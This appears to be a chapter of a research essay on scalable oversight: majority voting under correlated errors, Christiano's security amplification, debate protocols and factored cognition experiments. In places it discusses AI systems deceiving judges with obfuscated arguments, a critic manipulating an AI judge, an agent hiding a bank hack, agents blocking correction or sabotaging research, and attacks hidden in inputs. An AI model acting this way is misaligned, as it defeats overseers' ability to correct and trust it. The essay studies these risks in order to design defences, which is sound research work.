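Developers of AI systems often use a similar kind of redundancy, asking a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. How well this works depends on how the model's errors are spread across questions. One model with a 10% error rate might have a 10% chance of error on every question, while another might always get the same 10% of questions wrong and the rest right. With nine independent attempts at each two-choice question, voting reduces the first model's error rate to about 0.09%. The second model's error rate stays at 10% because it gives the same answer all nine times.

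A test that asks each question once can't distinguish these two models, but a distribution shift affects them differently. The first is equally reliable on every question, so a new mix of questions doesn't change its error rate, while the second could be wrong on every subquestion if the decomposer happens to ask only about its weak spots. Voting therefore helps least with the errors that a shift can concentrate. It can even increase them. If a model picks the wrong answer to a two-choice question 60% of the time, a majority vote over nine samples will be wrong 73% of the time.

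Real models make both kinds of error. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) represents this with a shared-failure state that affects all nine voters at once. Suppose this state occurs in 5% of cases, and each voter is wrong 90% of the time in that state and 5% of the time otherwise. A single voter is then wrong in about 9% of cases and the majority in 5%. Adding voters won't lower the majority's error rate further, because they fail together in the same 5% of cases.

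*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) offers some evidence for voting. It cites a gain of 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and argues that the errors there were close to independent. It also cites a finding that the gain shrinks as models become more accurate. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), about a mathematics competition, is less encouraging. If errors have average correlation ρ, N attempts are worth only N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts count as 2.6, and even an unlimited number counts as only 3.3. Giving each attempt a different reasoning strategy, which should have made the errors less alike, did not solve the problem.

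Using different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, especially among accurate models and among those that share a developer or a base architecture. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

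Software teams had run into this problem earlier. Hamlet and colleagues describe systems that run several versions of a program and take a majority vote. In experiments, the versions failed together too often to produce the expected gain. Hamlet and colleagues add that testing for such coincident failures is impractical.

A developer could try to measure how often models fail together and allow for it. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) proves that no method of choosing among the models' answers can exceed an accuracy ceiling of 100% minus the share of questions that every model gets wrong. That share has to be measured directly, because groups of models with the same pairwise correlation can differ greatly in how often they all fail. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses votes from 28 models on four tasks to predict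 the losses from voting on held-out items. But such measurements also depend on the mix of questions. If a decomposer asks a larger share of questions that every model gets wrong, the ceiling falls, even though the models haven't changed.

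## Can decomposition turn unfamiliar questions into familiar ones?

If every copy of a model makes the same error on a question, voting among the copies can't correct it. Splitting the question might, because no copy then has to answer the whole question. Paul Christiano, lead author on the 2018 amplification experiments, built an argument on this idea. If the argument holds, decomposition shifts the distribution helpfully, because the copies see only familiar subquestions even when the system receives an unfamiliar question.

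### Random failures and attacks

Christiano wanted AI agents to be "corrigible", meaning that they cooperate with the people they work for by being honest, volunteering useful information and following instructions. He considered a loss of corrigibility worse than wrong answers. He asked whether a large group of corrigible agents would stay corrigible while working on a problem together, given that any member can fail in two ways.

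Some failures are random, and Christiano imagines that he might feel an urge to watch the world burn on one day in a million. Reliability amplification, which he proposed in 2016, combines several agents to make such failures rarer. Three agents discuss a decision, and each proposes an action. Each agent then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the group picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. If each agent goes bad independently with probability ε, and two good agents can always outvote a bad one, the group fails only when at least two agents are bad, which has a probability of about 3ε².

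This gain has to outweigh the extra risk from splitting, because a system that relies on ten such groups can fail up to ten times as often as one group. If ε is 0.1%, a group of three fails 0.0003% of the time and ten groups fail at most 0.003% of the time, far less often than a single agent. If ε is 5%, ten groups can fail up to 7% of the time, more often than a single agent. The members therefore have to be fairly reliable. They also have to be able to agree. If a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, all equally likely, and members with different good answers can't settle on one, the failure rate stays at 1%.

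Christiano calls the other kind of failure an attack, meaning a sequence of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating. For example, a clever argument might persuade him to sabotage the group's work. Ten copies of him reading the same argument would all be persuaded, so voting wouldn't help. Security amplification is the problem of building a group that is harder to attack than any of its members.

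### The argument for security amplification

A group can keep splitting a complex question into simpler ones until they are too simple to split further. If the simplest attack on a single member is more complex than these final questions, the group can break any dangerous input into harmless pieces. A new model can then learn to imitate the group, and many copies of that model can form the next group. With each round, the simplest successful attack should become more complex and harder to find.

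Christiano lists five things the argument needs:

1. a procedure for splitting questions;
2. a suitable measure of complexity;
3. a reason to think that every question above the foundational level splits into strictly simpler ones;
4. a reason to think that the foundational questions are safe;
5. a reason to think that the group cooperates as long as every member does.

For the first, he proposed meta-execution, in which no member reads the whole input. Suppose an agent fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". When a message contains that phrase, one member learns only that the message has a sentence made up of a certain list of words. Each word is held by another copy of the agent, which can answer questions about it. A later member might work with "the claim that [x] has property [y]" and ask other copies about x and y as needed. The group could then understand the sentence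 without any member reading the phrase.

An attacker could still try to steer the group into writing the trigger phrase. Christiano answers that members can vary their wording at random, which makes it hard to force an unusual phrase out of them. He concedes that the method probably couldn't help if the trigger were a common phrase, like "one more".

### Why a shared subquestion is simpler

To define complexity, Christiano imagines that someone asks him to pick a question at random. He might type random characters, or ask about something that happened to him. Half the time, he would pick a question and then take one of the subquestions that come up in answering it. If μ(q) is the probability that this process produces question q, the complexity of q is

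k(q) = −log<sub>2</sub> μ(q).

Complexity is measured in bits. A 40-bit question comes up about once in a trillion draws, and a question with one bit less is twice as likely. A distribution of questions also has a complexity, the logarithm of the largest ratio between a question's probability under that distribution and its probability under μ. This is the ratio from the density-ratio bound, with μ as the validated distribution. A maximum ratio of 16.5, as in the permutation example, would be about 4 bits.

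Now suppose that each question has N subquestions, and that a subquestion s comes up under M different parent questions. The random process can produce s by choosing to pick a subquestion (probability 1/2), drawing one of the parents, and then picking s from that parent's subquestions (probability 1/N). Adding up the parents gives

μ(s) ≥ Σ μ(parent) / 2N.

If every parent has complexity k, the sum of their probabilities is M × 2<sup>−k</sup>, so

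k(s) ≤ k + log<sub>2</sub>(2N) − log<sub>2</sub>(M).

Picking out one subquestion costs log<sub>2</sub>(2N) bits, and having many parents saves log<sub>2</sub>(M) bits. With 16 subquestions per question, the cost is 5 bits. For parents of 40 bits each, the limits are:

| Parents sharing the subquestion | Bits saved | Highest complexity of the subquestion |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.3 | 40.7 bits |
| 32 | 5.0 | 40 bits |
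| 1,000 | 10.0 | 35 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 25.1 bits |

With twenty parents, the formula doesn't guarantee any reduction. It does so only with more than 32 parents, when someone who sees only the subquestion has less than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing which question it came from. Christiano's example of a widely shared subquestion is "when did [a] happen?", which could come up when someone asks whether an event helped cause the Great Depression, or whether an event was a consequence of the Spanish flu.

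By this measure, leaving out information about the parent question makes a subquestion simpler, but the answerer may need that information. For example, "Estimate interest rates on debt" could come from many parent questions, but it has no definite answer. Restoring the context, as in "Estimate the interest rate on a 30-year loan for a tramway in Bern", makes the subquestion easier to answer correctly but also more unusual, because far fewer parent questions would lead to it.

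Some good decompositions also fail the test. In the permutation task, the question σ<sup>22</sup>(x) generally has only four parents. They have exponent 44 or 45 and start at x or at the item that reaches x after 22 shuffles. Each parent produces two questions for the model, so 2N is also four and the guaranteed reduction is zero, even though the model found lower exponents easier. But the formula gives only an upper limit, and the random process may produce a simple question in other ways.

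Christiano himself wrote, "There's no way that this is the right definition to use." He expected a better analysis to need a decomposition that links any small set of subquestions to a much larger set of parent questions, a property mathematicians call small-set expansion.

### How simple is safe?

The fourth requirement, that the foundational questions are safe, can be partly tested. Christiano estimated that one person writing a question every 30 seconds, full time, would produce about 200,000 a year, and ten people 2 million. He suspected that a little deliberate searching would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling. A team could then do the equivalent of checking 100 million random questions for attacks on a careful, well-briefed person. He felt fairly safe relying on 10<sup>8</sup> questions (about 27 bits) containing no attack, and quite unsafe relying on 10<sup>30</sup>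 (about 100 bits). He wasn't sure where between the two the attacks would begin.

A 40-bit question is therefore in the uncertain range. If every subquestion had a thousand equally complex parents, four rounds of splitting would reduce it to subquestions of about 20 bits. A 20-bit question should come up about 100 times in 100 million random draws, so the testers would almost certainly have seen it, and splitting would have turned an unfamiliar question into familiar ones.

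But both halves of this calculation are uncertain. Nobody has counted how many parents real subquestions have, and μ describes how one man imagines picking questions, so testers could only approximate it. Something similar worked on a small scale in Yang and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, where long problems broke down into subproblems of familiar lengths, but nobody chose those problems to break the model.

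### Skills that do not survive splitting

In March 2018, Christiano's *Prize for probable problems* offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach to AI safety was doomed. The first possible fatal problem he listed was that some parts of human thinking may be both too big to learn safely from a person and impossible to split safely.

Wei Dai, a writer on AI alignment, gives translation as an example of this. Someone who has read a lot of English and French can translate a sentence without being able to explain how. They can use that knowledge only when they see the whole sentence, and in meta-execution no one ever does. Christiano accepts that the translations would be worse. After enough rounds, the system might have no knowledge of French at all and could only recommend consulting a dictionary.

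He proposes to split tasks anyway. This would produce what he calls an impoverished overseer, who can respond only to perhaps the billion most common questions. He thinks this might be enough if large groups of such overseers could still learn to do anything, including how to safely use outside sources such as human translators. The system would then learn French from those sources, and its own foundational questions could stay simple. He considers it an open question whether such groups could become arbitrarily capable.

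In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai (2018) extends the objection to cooperation. To split a request helpfully, a person has to understand what it means, have some idea of who is asking, and balance the request against that person's values. Much of this knowledge is as hard to put into words as a translator's. People with a shallow grasp of a language often don't notice that a sentence is ambiguous, so an overseer trained on small pieces would take requests too literally without realizing it. Learning from outside experts involves the same choice between large pieces, which risk exposing the expert to an attack, and small ones, which leave out what the system needs to learn.

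Dai gives the example of an AI that is asked to make money and secretly hacks into the user's bank, not knowing that this is against the user's morals. In the comments on Dai's post, Christiano replies that this would be a failure of competence, which he expects a competent agent to avoid. The AI would count as uncooperative only if it did something like hide the hack because it knew the user would otherwise correct it. He argues that people can fix such mistakes as long as the agent leaves them able to correct it.

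This reply saves the argument by allowing answers to the foundational questions to be wrong, as long as they contain no attempt to escape correction. That standard is too weak to support a claim that a comparison of transit designs is reliable, because an overseer who honestly misreads "such a project" still returns the wrong interest rate.

Christiano awarded Dai's post and the surrounding discussion $5,000, the largest of three prizes. In the prize thread, he also told a commenter that one of their earlier comments had forced him to lower his overall goals for security amplification, though he believed the scheme survived in a slightly different form.

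### When every piece is safe but the whole is not

The fifth requirement fails if a group of cooperative members can behave uncooperatively. Christiano gives an example with two innocent-looking subquestions: "What does the user want?" and "What behavior is best according to those values?" The second treats the answer to the first as final. An agent working backwards from a slightly wrong list of values could conclude that it should stop the user from interfering with its pursuit of them. In his exchange with Dai, he recommends asking what to do given a best guess about the user's values, which leaves room for checking the guess. He also concedes that "a giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned".

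The $3,000 second prize went to the commenter eric_langlois for a more general version of this problem. A system that splits and recombines questions flexibly enough to be useful can probably carry out any computation, even if nobody designed it to. An attacker could then hide a program in the input and have the group run it, with each member performing one harmless step. eric_langlois compares this to return-oriented programming, a hacking technique that strings together fragments of a program's existing code to make it do something new. He credits William Saunders with the further point that members who see less of the input are less able to notice what the group is doing.

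In the hidden-program case, the system could fail even if every subquestion were familiar and every answer correct. This failure would fall under d in the earlier bound of d + n × e, where d stands for mistakes in how the system splits and combines questions.

### The 2018 exchange about unfamiliar questions

Another commenter in the prize thread raised the distribution shift directly. In their reading of amplification, each version of the model trains the next, and a version that can't answer a question passes it to the version before it. Each version therefore has to detect which questions are outside its training. If it misses one, it may train the next version on something false, and the risk grows with the number of versions. If each of 50 versions has a 1% chance of a miss, the chance of at least one miss is 39%.

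The commenter saw two further difficulties. First, a question that has come down several levels may be very strange to the version that receives it, which makes it easier to recognize as unfamiliar but also leaves that version badly equipped to deal with it. Second, nobody can train an early version to recognize the questions that much later versions will generate, because those questions don't exist yet. Each round of amplification expands both what the system can answer and the range of questions that come up.

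Christiano disagreed about the mechanism. He replied that the system deals with an unfamiliar question by splitting it until the subtasks are within the training distribution, not by handing hard cases to earlier versions as slower, more trustworthy advisers. However, he accepted the commenter's main point. The distribution does shift as amplification proceeds, and developers need a guarantee on a distribution they can't sample from. He called this "clearly pretty hard", though significantly easier than the full problem of making AI safe.

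His guarantee also allows an agent to guess wrongly about what someone wants, as long as it treats the guess as provisional and does nothing that would be irreversibly bad if the guess were wrong. He was optimistic that a model could learn never to make an irreversible mistake, but thought this might be the diciest part of the scheme.

A commenter elsewhere in the thread gave a separate reason to keep the pieces small. People can provide training examples only for limited amounts of information, produced in fairly normal circumstances. If later versions could share all their information, they would have to process far more of it, some produced in much stranger circumstances. Limiting the information each call receives keeps its input closer to the training examples. Unlike the argument from complexity, this one doesn't depend on how many parents a subquestion has, and it applies equally to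 ordinary mistakes and attacks.

### Later developments

Later in 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that trained models have hidden flaws on inputs that look typical but aren't, and that a system under heavy optimization will produce such inputs. Christiano answered that the model trains on exactly the strange inputs the system generates. When the distribution shifts, developers can retrain on the new one, repeating until the distribution stops changing. He agreed that this doesn't work if even a tiny share of failures would be catastrophic, for instance if a model used its one failure to disable the process for correcting it.

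Security amplification, the original defense, was supposed to keep unfamiliar questions from reaching the model. Retraining instead teaches the model to handle them, so that its training continues to cover the questions as they change. For ordinary errors, retraining is probably more practical.

Christiano later added a note to his 2016 proposal saying it was now clear that meta-execution can't work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible. The idea has had little follow-up since. A reader who searched the forum LessWrong found only one passing reference to security amplification or meta-execution in three years.

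Research on rare, severe failures continued separately. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, which came out of work at OpenAI that Christiano mentored, is about models that do well in training but still behave unacceptably on some input. In the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler credits Christiano with dividing the alignment problem into giving good feedback on a system's actions and avoiding catastrophic failures. Decomposition mainly addresses the first part, and security amplification was an attempt to make it address the second as well.

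*AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* (2023), from the research organization FAR.AI, gives a reason to expect attacks even when no person is trying to cause one. It points out that in most proposals for overseeing advanced AI, one model gives feedback to another that is in training. If the overseer has a weakness, training rewards the other model for exploiting it, so the "attacker" may just be the algorithm that adjusts that model's weights.

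## What happens when a debater chooses the subquestions?

In amplification, the person writing the subquestions wants the answerer to get them right. In debate, the writer is an AI that may be defending a false answer, and it wins if nobody finds the mistake. The opponent answers by working out which subclaim is false, and the judge answers by ruling on the last one. A dishonest debater gains whenever either of them gets a question wrong, so it has a reason to ask the questions they would get wrong.

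### An easy question with intractable parts

A computer can quickly test whether a large number is prime. The Miller-Rabin test, for example, can show that a number is composite (a product of smaller numbers) without finding any of its factors. Finding the factors is far harder, and no known method does it in a reasonable time for the product of two very large primes. RSA encryption depends on this difficulty.

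*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) explains how a dishonest debater could exploit this gap. Suppose x is such a product and the debater says that x is prime. It only has to rule out factors up to the square root of x, so it divides those numbers into intervals and claims, for each one, that the interval contains no factor. The opponent can run the primality test, so it knows that one of these claims is false, but it would have to find the factor to say which one. If it guesses, the debater divides the chosen interval into smaller ones and makes the same claim about each.

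For RSA-2048, a 617-digit composite number, the smaller factor is below about 1.6 × 10<sup>308</sup>. If each split produces 100 intervals, it takes about 154 splits to reach single numbers, and an opponent guessing at random would find the factor about once in 10<sup>308</sup> debates. In the other debates, the judge would end up with a true statement, that some particular number doesn't divide RSA-2048, and would side with the liar.

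Average accuracy on the subquestions can be high even when this happens. With 1,000 intervals, an answerer that always replies "no factor here" is right 99.9% of the time, but the combined answer is always wrong. The earlier bound of n × e still holds, but here it is 1,000 × 0.1%, or 100%.

### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). An obfuscated argument contains a flaw that both debaters know exists but neither can locate. Irving and others had raised the general problem years before, and Barnes and Christiano added evidence that people can build such arguments in ordinary language. They had been testing debate with human debaters and judges on physics questions, and as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every question they were studying.

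They didn't expect the RSA-2048 example itself to defeat debate, because an honest debater could probably persuade the judge that a primality proof is much easier to check than a claim about factors. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart from honest ones, which were also long and fragile. Two honest arguments had each reached about 30 steps with less than half written out. The honest side could have won on some of the final steps only if the judge had been at least 99% confident.

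To build an obfuscated argument, a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has an even chance of being true if it is wrong, then argues that the subclaim supports the answer. Barnes and Christiano also give a version in formal logic, in which a debater defending a false claim F chooses any statement A with an even chance of being true and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. Splitting each of them in a similar way doubles the number of claims but still leaves only one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and even the debater who wrote them doesn't know which one is false. A reviewer who samples a few will almost certainly miss it.

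Amplification can have the same problem. In the comments on the post, Barnes described the equivalent in amplification as a decomposition that includes questions the model can't answer. A helpful decomposer might produce such a decomposition by accident, but debate training can reward a model for learning to produce them.

The debaters could instead write out the complete argument and have every step checked, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version a human can follow may be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people could trust an argument only if random checks would probably expose a flaw in it, either because the argument is small or because it takes many flaws to overturn. Later researchers designed two protocols for the second kind of argument.

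### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues no longer ask the opponent to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, defends an answer. The other, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true, and the prover has to show where those probabilities are wrong. A debate runs as follows:

1. The prover answers the top-level question yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The prover earns a small reward if a random draw from that probability matches its answer.
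2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right.
3. The prover splits the question into subclaims. Both sides know the rule for combining the answers.
4. The estimator gives a probability to every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
5. A random draw from these probabilities picks one combination, and the rule turns it into a yes or a no. The prover gains if this result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction it predicted, and loses if the difference goes the other way. The estimator's score is always the opposite.
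6. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with the estimator's probability for that subclaim.
7. After a fixed number of splits, a human judge answers the last subclaim, and this answer replaces the random draw in the scoring.

Suppose the estimator gives a 30% chance that the first of two transit designs is cheaper, and the prover says this is too low. If the estimator's own probabilities for construction, interest and maintenance costs imply a 90% chance, the prover gains an average of 0.6 points times the round's stakes. To avoid this loss, the estimator would also have to underrate some of the subclaims. The prover can then pursue one of those, and eventually the judge will rule on it.

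In the primality example, the estimator labels x composite and gives each of 100 intervals a 1% chance of containing the factor. These outputs are consistent, so the prover gains nothing from the consistency check. It then has to pick an interval without knowing where the factor is. If the judge rules immediately and the prover claims that 99% is too low a probability for "no factor here", the prover gains 0.01 points in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, which averages to zero. A prover that can't locate the flaw therefore gains nothing on average from the estimator's uncertainty about it.

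Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any prover, there is an estimator that needs only moderately more computation than the prover and whose probabilities the prover can't, on average, distinguish from the truth. The proof uses a procedure that starts with equal probabilities for every combination of answers. It repeatedly finds a test within the prover's abilities that separates these estimates from the true answers, then adjusts the estimates to remove the difference. The procedure must end after a limited number of adjustments. Nobody can run it in practice because every step requires the true answers, so the proof shows that a good estimator exists but not that training will find one.

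The proof first fixes the prover and then fits the estimator to the subclaims that this prover produces, so the prover's own subquestions are in effect the validated distribution. If the prover then learned to split questions differently, the estimator would still be fitted to the old subclaims, so it has to keep adapting during training.

The estimator also depends on the prover splitting each claim into only a few subclaims. For q subclaims, the theorem's limit on the estimator's size includes a factor of 2<sup>3q</sup>, which is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

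### What the theorem assumes

One assumption, provability, is that for nearly all top-level questions, an honest prover can answer both the question and every subclaim in its decomposition. A prover doesn't meet this condition if it knows an answer from long experience but can't answer the questions that would justify it.

The other assumption, stability, limits how much small errors in the subanswers can affect the combined answer. A split has stability ρ if, whenever each subanswer has at most a chance ε of being wrong,

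chance that the combined answer is wrong ≤ ρ × ε.

By the union bound, ρ is at most the number of subclaims, so the assumption is useful when ρ is much smaller than that. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of asking whether most studies of a drug find it effective. If 200 out of 300 studies do, at least 50 of those 200 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. Spreading 50 errors evenly over the 200 studies gives each a 25% chance of being wrong, and any other way of always overturning the result gives at least one of them a chance at least that high. The stability is therefore 4, even though there are 300 subclaims.

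An earlier version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which led to a mistake in its main theorem. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the mistake, and became co-authors. The corrected definition uses each subclaim's overall probability of being wrong, and the limit must hold no matter how the errors are correlated.

Stability also determines the scoring. If the estimator's probability for a claim is wrong by 40 percentage points and ρ is 4, the estimator must either contradict itself in the next round or be wrong by at least 10 points on some subclaim. Its error can shrink by a factor of 4 in each round, so the stakes grow by the same factor. With three splits, the stakes are 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4 for the splits and 1 for the judge's ruling. An honest prover that catches the estimator in a late round therefore gains more than it lost in earlier rounds.

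If both assumptions hold, then whatever the estimator does, an honest prover can expect to score at least 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> on nearly every top-level question, where d is the number of splits. For ρ = 4 and d = 3, this is 1/256. Soundness, the guarantee against dishonest provers, holds on average over top-level questions. In the same example, for any prover, some estimator can hold its average score to about 1/256 times the share of questions it answers correctly, or about 0.9/256 for a prover that is right 90% of the time.

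We can't tell from such an average which questions the prover gets wrong, and the average depends on the mix of top-level questions used in training. If the prover is wrong on 1% of the training questions, and users ask some kinds of question up to ten times as often as they appeared in training, the density-ratio bound allows an error rate of up to 10%.

Soundness doesn't require stability. If a prover can only defend its answer with an unstable split, it will lose on average, even when the answer is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because their protocol can't distinguish true from false arguments of that kind. Mathematical proofs are a natural example of such arguments, because one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write computer-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and use prover-estimator debate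 for the rest.

An early trial did not get far enough to test any of this. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small language models to play both roles on questions about long passages of text. In the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no clear upward trend. In a sample debate from a larger one, the subclaims drifted from the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave each a probability near 50%. Guan and Hou don't regard this as a refutation of the theory. Their models had at most 8 billion parameters, the debates were shallow, and they didn't test obfuscated arguments. But the trial suggests that a theorem about what a good estimator could do does not yet provide a method for training one.

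### A guarantee for every question

In October 2026, the three researchers who had corrected the theorem published a different protocol with Brown-Cohen. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) keeps the stability condition but removes the estimator. The prover answers the question, splits it into subclaims and answers each one. These answers must combine to give its original answer. A challenger then calculates ρ for the split. If ρ is above an agreed limit, the prover loses at once. Otherwise the challenger picks a subclaim at random, using weights from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim. After d splits, the judge rules on the last subclaim.

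In the drug example, the challenger would pick one of the 200 studies that the prover counts as support. If there is no majority, at least 50 of those 200 are wrongly counted, so the challenger has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false subclaim. To defend it, the prover must answer another question falsely, so the next split again gives at least a 1 in 4 chance. After three splits with ρ = 4, the judge has at least a 1 in 64 chance of seeing a false claim. In general, the chance of catching a lie in a single run is at least 1/ρ<sup>d</sup>.

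Repeating the debate raises this chance, but it works well only when ρ is small. A narrower majority makes ρ larger. If the prover says that 50 out of 99 studies support the drug, one wrongly counted study would overturn the result. The challenger might have to check all 50 to find it, so ρ is 50. If the prover's conclusion requires all 99 studies to be right, ρ is 99.

| The prover's claim at each split | ρ | Guaranteed chance of catching a lie in one run, after three splits | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
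|---|---|---|---|
| 200 of 300 studies support it | 4 | 1 in 64 | 191 |
| 50 of 99 studies support it | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | about 374,000 |
| All 99 studies support it | 99 | 1 in 970,299 | about 2.9 million |

With the limit set at 4, a prover that made either of the two lower claims would lose. Li and colleagues consider this reasonable when the evidence depends on fuzzy human judgments, because people should distrust a conclusion that one misjudged study could reverse.

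The challenger only has to understand how the subclaims combine and never has to decide whether one is true, so a dishonest prover gains nothing by choosing subclaims the challenger can't answer. The guarantee also holds for each top-level question separately, so a change in what users ask doesn't weaken it. An honest prover still has to find a stable split and answer its subclaims correctly, so the protocol works for the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate.

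Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only ask the judge questions and receive answers. After three splits, each with a stability of at least 4, a checker needs at least 58 rulings to be right 95% of the time if the final subclaims are all different. This is true even if the checker can see the whole tree of subclaims and has an honest challenger to help. Beating this limit would require some knowledge of how the judge reaches answers. If the judge were a computer program, that could mean reading its code, but Li and colleagues doubt that anything similar is possible for human judgment.

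### The judge can still be wrong

Both protocols treat the judge's answers to the final subclaims as correct by definition. But the prover writes those subclaims, and a dishonest prover can look for false ones that the judge will accept. In the three-split example, a false subclaim might reach the judge in only 1 run out of 64. If the judge accepts it every time, 98.4% of the judge's answers are correct, but no number of runs will expose the lie.

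Random errors cause a different problem. If the judge has a 1% chance of wrongly ruling against any true subclaim, an honest prover has about a 15% chance of getting through 191 runs without a loss. A developer therefore couldn't treat a single loss as proof of a lie, and would have to compare how often provers lose.

Style alone can sway human judges. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) analysed verdicts from 369 people who each read one AI-written debate about a detective story with a known culprit. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or anchoring (the tendency to cling to early information). These changes moved verdicts toward the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

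Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six language models, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of typical rhetoric. This selection is fairly realistic, because a debater in training would also keep whatever works. But the participants read a complete debate, and a judge who rules on only one small factual claim may be harder to sway.

Large training runs would probably use a language model as the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report experiments at Google DeepMind on competition mathematics. When a model was trained without a critic on a judge's verdicts, its scores kept rising while its real accuracy peaked and then fell. Adding a critic that argued against each solution closed about 45% of the gap between that peak and the one reached by training on the correct answers. But the critic also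 learned to manipulate the judge, for instance by writing in capitals about catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. The researchers limited the length of its visible output because accuracy collapsed in preliminary experiments without a limit. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate was better than hearing from one side, but only when the weak judge was above a certain level of capability.

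### A safety case that depends on the judge

A safety case sets out a developer's reasons and evidence for believing that a system can be used safely for a particular purpose. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. Most of the authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute. The developers in the sketch train the agent with a protocol such as prover-estimator debate and then argue for four claims:

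1. The agent has learned to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small while the agent is in use.
4. So few errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

The claim about wrong answers requires reliable human input "over the relevant distribution of human-judged queries". These queries are the final subclaims, and their distribution depends on what the trained debaters choose to argue about. Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random errors to average out during training, but not systematic errors, which debaters could learn to exploit. Because a model would stand in for the human judges during training, the developers would also have to show that it imitates them faithfully.

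Trial debates could provide some of the evidence. In mathematics, developers can compare the judges' rulings with known answers, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that good results there may not carry over to questions without known answers. The safety case would then rest on an inherited claim that the judges are reliable. One proposed safeguard lets debaters block subclaims on which they expect people to be biased.

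Splitting also creates a weakness that tests of judges on single questions wouldn't reveal. A debater could use the same term with different meanings in different subclaims, and a judge who sees only one of them wouldn't notice. Barnes and Christiano proposed cross-examination to address this. The opponent questions a saved copy of the debater about what it meant, and the copy's answers can't depend on which branch the debate later followed. Prover-estimator debate doesn't include this check.

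To keep the error rate low in use, the sketch relies on online training, which continues after deployment. The agent's answers and actions go through the same debate process, and developers regularly retrain it on the results. If the company's researchers begin asking a new kind of question, the debaters soon train on it and on the subclaims it leads to. Retraining is a common remedy for distribution shift, but here it depends on the same judge. If the judge gets some of the new subclaims wrong, retraining will teach the agent those mistakes.

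The agent could also do damage before the next update. Buhl and colleagues therefore limit the sketch to low-stakes settings, where the maximum harm from one decision, multiplied by the number of decisions between updates, is small compared with everything at stake. Their agent works in an offline data center for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a research paper. The developers then reset the data center. A separately trained checker debates the paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time.

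If the agent takes 1,000 actions in a session and 1% of them are bad on average, the developers need good reason to believe that successful sabotage would take many more than ten bad actions. Buhl and colleagues assume that each error is as harmful as it could be, because the agent might save its misbehavior for cases that the judge can't catch.

When a single mistake could be disastrous, the developers can no longer defend the last two claims, because retraining would come too late. Buhl and colleagues suggest applying similar checks to proposed actions before the agent carries them out, but they are far from confident that this would be enough. Even in low-stakes settings, they don't consider the argument strong with current techniques, and they leave the evidence for stability blank because they aren't yet sure how to support it.

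## What have factored cognition experiments found?

The debate protocols work only if hard questions split into parts that people or models can answer well. Researchers have tested this since 2018 with factored cognition experiments, in which they divide a problem into many small tasks and give each to a worker (a person or a separate model call) who sees little of the rest. Most of these experiments scored only the final answer. A few also scored the parts, though a worker can be right about the text they see and still be wrong about the original question.

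### Ought's experiments with people

Ought (2018) tested factored cognition mostly on reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Groups of 7 to 10 people met online for seven one-hour sessions, in which a web app showed each person one subquestion at a time, usually for 90 seconds. One person working alone needs 5 to 10 minutes to answer an SAT reading question, but the groups needed at least one or two hours, so they solved only a few. Ought believed they could have solved many or all of the questions with more time, and concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It did not report how accurate the subanswers were.

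To save time, Ought added "oracles", people who had all the background information and directly answered the subquestions that seemed least informative to split further. The drawback is that Ought couldn't learn how well ordinary workers would have answered them.

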